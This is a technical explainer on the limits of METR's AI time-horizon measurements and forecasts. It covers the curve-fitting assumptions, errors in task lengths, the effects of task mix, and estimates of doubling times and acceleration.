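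Past errors usually give a more realistic interval than the fitted curve does, because the curve's interval is calculated as if the curve had the right shape. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an average miss of 6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 6/0.8 = 7.5 points and a 95% interval of about ±15 points. Forecasts for single tasks occasionally miss by a lot, so their intervals should be wider than this calculation gives.

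Uncertainty intervals for the date when a score will be reached are lopsided. Suppose the forecast score follows the logistic curve σ(t), with t in years, which reaches 90% at t = 2.2. If the true curve is 5 points higher, it reaches 90% about half a year earlier; if it is 5 points lower, it reaches 90% nine months later, and if it is 10 points lower, it never does. The intervals of Pimpale and colleagues have the same long tail towards late dates.

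If nobody has audited the test, the forecaster should try two or three plausible upper limits and publish a forecast for each. If 84% and 77% are both defensible, as in the example above, publishing only one of them hides a seven-point disagreement. When the date for a milestone depends mainly on the assumed limit, we will learn more by using a harder test than by fitting a better curve.

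## What happens to time-horizon forecasts when the tasks become too easy?

METR's time horizon is a length of time instead of a percentage, so it has no maximum score for forecasters to guess. But METR estimates it from a fixed set of tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the curve the analyst assumes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To estimate each task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 29% of the tasks had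 no usable timing, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a newcomer, such as a freelancer, would need for the task. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours.

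### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

METR gives a model the following probability of completing a task of length t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both numbers separately for each model. Taking the logit of both sides turns the formula into one for the odds of success:

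p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

At 80% the odds are 4 to 1. Setting the right-hand side to 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the slope is 0.6, the 80% horizon is (1/4)^1.67 ≈ 0.099 times as long, or about 1.2 hours. These values are close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

The 80% horizon isn't independent evidence, because it is calculated from the same two numbers as the 50% horizon. A January 2026 METR note by one of the 2025 paper's main authors explains that if a model gets better at tasks it passes only 20% of the time, its 80% horizon can *fall*, because the fitted curve becomes shallower. According to the note, METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If broken tasks capped success at 98%,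 every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### Three more passes can double the horizon

Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Suppose that all of them took exactly 12 hours, that the slope was known to be 0.6, and that these tasks alone determined the horizon. The odds formula then gives

| Tasks passed out of 31 | Success rate | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52% | 13 hours |
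| 19 | 61% | 26 hours |
| 22 | 71% | 53 hours |

If a model passed all 31 tasks, the results would set a minimum for its time horizon but no maximum, just as a perfect score puts no upper limit on ability.

The real fit also uses the shorter tasks, but its estimate is still very uncertain. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as any task in the suite.

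A second attempt at the same task adds much less information than an attempt at a new task, because repeated attempts tend to have the same result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

### Mistakes on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

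The results on short tasks also affect the estimate, sometimes in the wrong direction. In March 2026 METR published a detailed check of its own method, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, after finding an error in the fit. Until then, the fit had maximised

10 · log-likelihood − (sum of the squared slopes)

The second term is a regularization penalty, which discourages extreme parameter values. Here it made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than the horizon, so the data mainly determine the part of the curve where the model usually succeeds. From there, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. For example, a curve that passes through 66% at four hours reaches 50% at about 12 hours with a slope of 0.6, but at about 10 hours with a slope of 0.7. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.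 The penalty had tended to lower the horizons of weak models.

METR then changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours.

The reason is that maximum likelihood heavily penalises confident mistakes. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success and the model fails, the log-likelihood falls by log(1/0.001) ≈ 6.9. If the curve predicts 98%, the same failure costs 3.9. A few careless failures on very short tasks therefore favor a shallow curve. Here are the predictions of a shallow curve and a steep one, with slopes chosen to roughly match METR's two results for Opus 4.6:

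| Task length | Horizon 12 hours, slope 0.6 | Horizon 9 hours, slope 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

Even if all 31 long tasks took 16 hours, a success rate measured on them would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, as large as the difference between the curves at that length.

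METR tried eleven other ways to fit the data. One gave all models the same slope. Another multiplied every predicted probability by 0.995, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others used differently shaped S-curves or averaged the results of tasks of similar length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

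METR compared the methods by cross-validation, leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitting the curve and predicting the results on the missing family. The version with a common slope did best, and METR's figures imply that it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* later confirmed that it beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. But several other curves did almost as well in METR's test. Cross-validation is also a weak test of frontier models' horizons, because 197 of the 228 tasks take less than eight hours, and a curve can predict those well but still cross 50% at the wrong length.

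### Five research tasks and a difference of almost five hours

METR keeps most of its tasks secret, but outsiders can see 34 of them, about 15%. When METR left those out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%.

Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, success rates rose from 0, 25, 25 and 50% with Opus 4.5, the previous model, to 100, 100, 86 and 100% with Opus 4.6.

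Training on the public tasks could produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve optimizing something, so its gain on RE-Bench may well be real. Even if it is, a 12-hour horizon depends on how many tasks of that type the suite contains. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

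### Errors in the task lengths

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, according to its January 2026 announcement of Time Horizon 1.1.

Regression to the mean implies that many of the longest tasks are probably shorter than listed, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated its length. This inflates the horizons of the best models. As a simple check, METR treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

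METR also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the task lengths, but anyone can add more and see what happens:

1. Multiply the task lengths by random errors, with λ times as much variance as the real errors are thought to have.
2. Refit the horizon, and repeat this for 200 artificial data sets at each value of λ.
3. Fit a curve to the results, here horizon(λ) = observed horizon · exp(bλ).
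4. Set λ to −1, which corresponds to removing the noise already there.

For Opus 4.6 with METR's standard curve, b comes out at about 0.45. Doubling the noise variance would therefore raise the horizon by about 56% on average, and removing the noise would lower it by 36%. The results for four of the curves were:

| Curve | All tasks, before correction | All tasks, after SIMEX | Private tasks, after SIMEX |
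|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Maximum success of 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Same slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Weibull (a differently shaped curve) | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

After the correction, the curves agree much better with one another. This agreement is mildly reassuring about the choice of curve, but much less so about the correction. Step 4 extends the fitted curve into a range with no data. In simulations, doubling the noise variance sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR can't rule out any true correction from zero to 60%.

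Another problem with the timings could make METR's horizons too short rather than too long. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, although a failed six-hour attempt suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), including these failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. METR had left them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. The two corrections are similar in size and opposite in direction, so neither justifies a confident claim that METR's horizons are too long or too short.

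### Measurements above 16 hours

In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called even the expanded suite nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives that model's horizon as "at least 16 hours". In June, METR published a post on the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider the figures robust.

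Mythos Preview's 16-hour time horizon is a lower bound. A forecaster who enters it as an exact value will make the trend too flat if the true value is higher. Leaving the model out also biases the trend, because the models the suite fails to measure are the strong ones.

The remedy is a harder suite, and METR released one on November 20, 2026. The full title of its report on the results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about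 a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Faisal took the first figure from another news outlet, so both deserve some caution.

Adding longer tasks doesn't guarantee that the new horizons will be on the same scale as the old ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans took, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch among tasks that take weeks. If there is, a small gain in ability would greatly increase the horizon.

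When METR gave models the open-ended task of designing new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another open-ended task. A horizon based on tasks that a computer can grade may therefore overstate what models can do when the work requires judgment.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses company data to argue that benchmarks overstate time horizons. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that benchmarks imply horizons 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. But he infers those longer horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, so part of the gap could come from that conversion. Another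 part comes from the definition, because METR measures task length by how long newcomers take, and an expert can sometimes do the same task up to ten times faster. His argument about growth is stronger. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend would predict, and a fixed difference between newcomers and experts can't explain that.

### Doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days

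Forecasters usually extend the trend rather than any single horizon, so the doubling time matters most. The January 2026 announcement from METR compares the old suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | One-month horizon on the new suite's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
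| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The last column starts from Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and has an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. A month of work is about 167 hours, so reaching it from there takes about five doublings. Changing only the starting year moves the forecast by 17 months.

The task mix explains the differences between the two suites. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35 and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. On a line through just the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the doubling time shrinks from 5.6 months to 5.0, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. (After the March correction, Opus 4.5's horizon moved again, to about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.)

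The choice of models also affects the trend. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on the new suite. It did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the trend since 2019 combines results from the old and new suites. Eleven of the 14 were state of the art when they came out. Fitting a trend to record holders favors lucky measurements, just as the best of several test scores is biased upward, and the bias grows as measurements get noisier near the top of the suite's range. Some strong models are missing from the trend because they had no published horizon, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as of August 2026, according to METR's page.

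One uncertain horizon can dominate a short trend with so few points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. If Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, the doubling time over that year was 3.3 months. With the 7-hour figure from the private tasks, it was 4.2 months. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and those limits would give doubling times of 5.2 and 2.0 months.

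### Exponential growth or faster?

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is superexponential, and the long-run forecast is very different. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite. With a constant doubling time of four months, the horizon would have grown about a thousandfold by then. After the first year, however, the horizon would have grown by a factor of 10.4 with the shrinking doubling time and 8 with the constant one. That difference is easy to miss when each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

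The reanalysis described earlier shows the same problem with real data. Four statistical models fitted METR's results about equally well, though one had a constant doubling time, two accelerated and one levelled off. A METR researcher replied that most of these models would probably fit badly if the results went back to 2019. When the analyst added the older results, the four models still fitted almost equally well.

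METR defends the exponential trend by citing its original paper, where an exponential fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also sees no evidence of a slowdown that would justify an S-curve. The comparison of fits is a good argument against linear growth and that particular hyperbola, but it doesn't rule out a mild acceleration. It also leaves out the four strongest models behind the 89-day figure, which came out later.

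The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from outside the time-horizon data. In a separate investigation of Anthropic, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported the result. If each doubling of the time horizon took the same number of index points, Anthropic's doubling time would have nearly halved. But the finding covers only one developer, and Naam notes that Anthropic was catching up with the frontier during part of the period. A single increase in speed is also compatible with exponential growth at the new rate.

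The January note for METR leaves open whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but it defends the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. That is about 13 doublings, so an error of a factor of two at one end changes the average doubling time by only about 8%. Over the single year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the same error would change it by more than a quarter. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports the long-run trend, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the trend.

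The METR author is less sure about the recent acceleration, because METR has no human completion times for most of the longer tasks. If METR consistently misjudged the lengths of these tasks, it would also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. He finds it plausible that growth will eventually become superexponential, since an AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. But there is little evidence about how quickly the doubling time will shrink. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, changing only this assumption moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.
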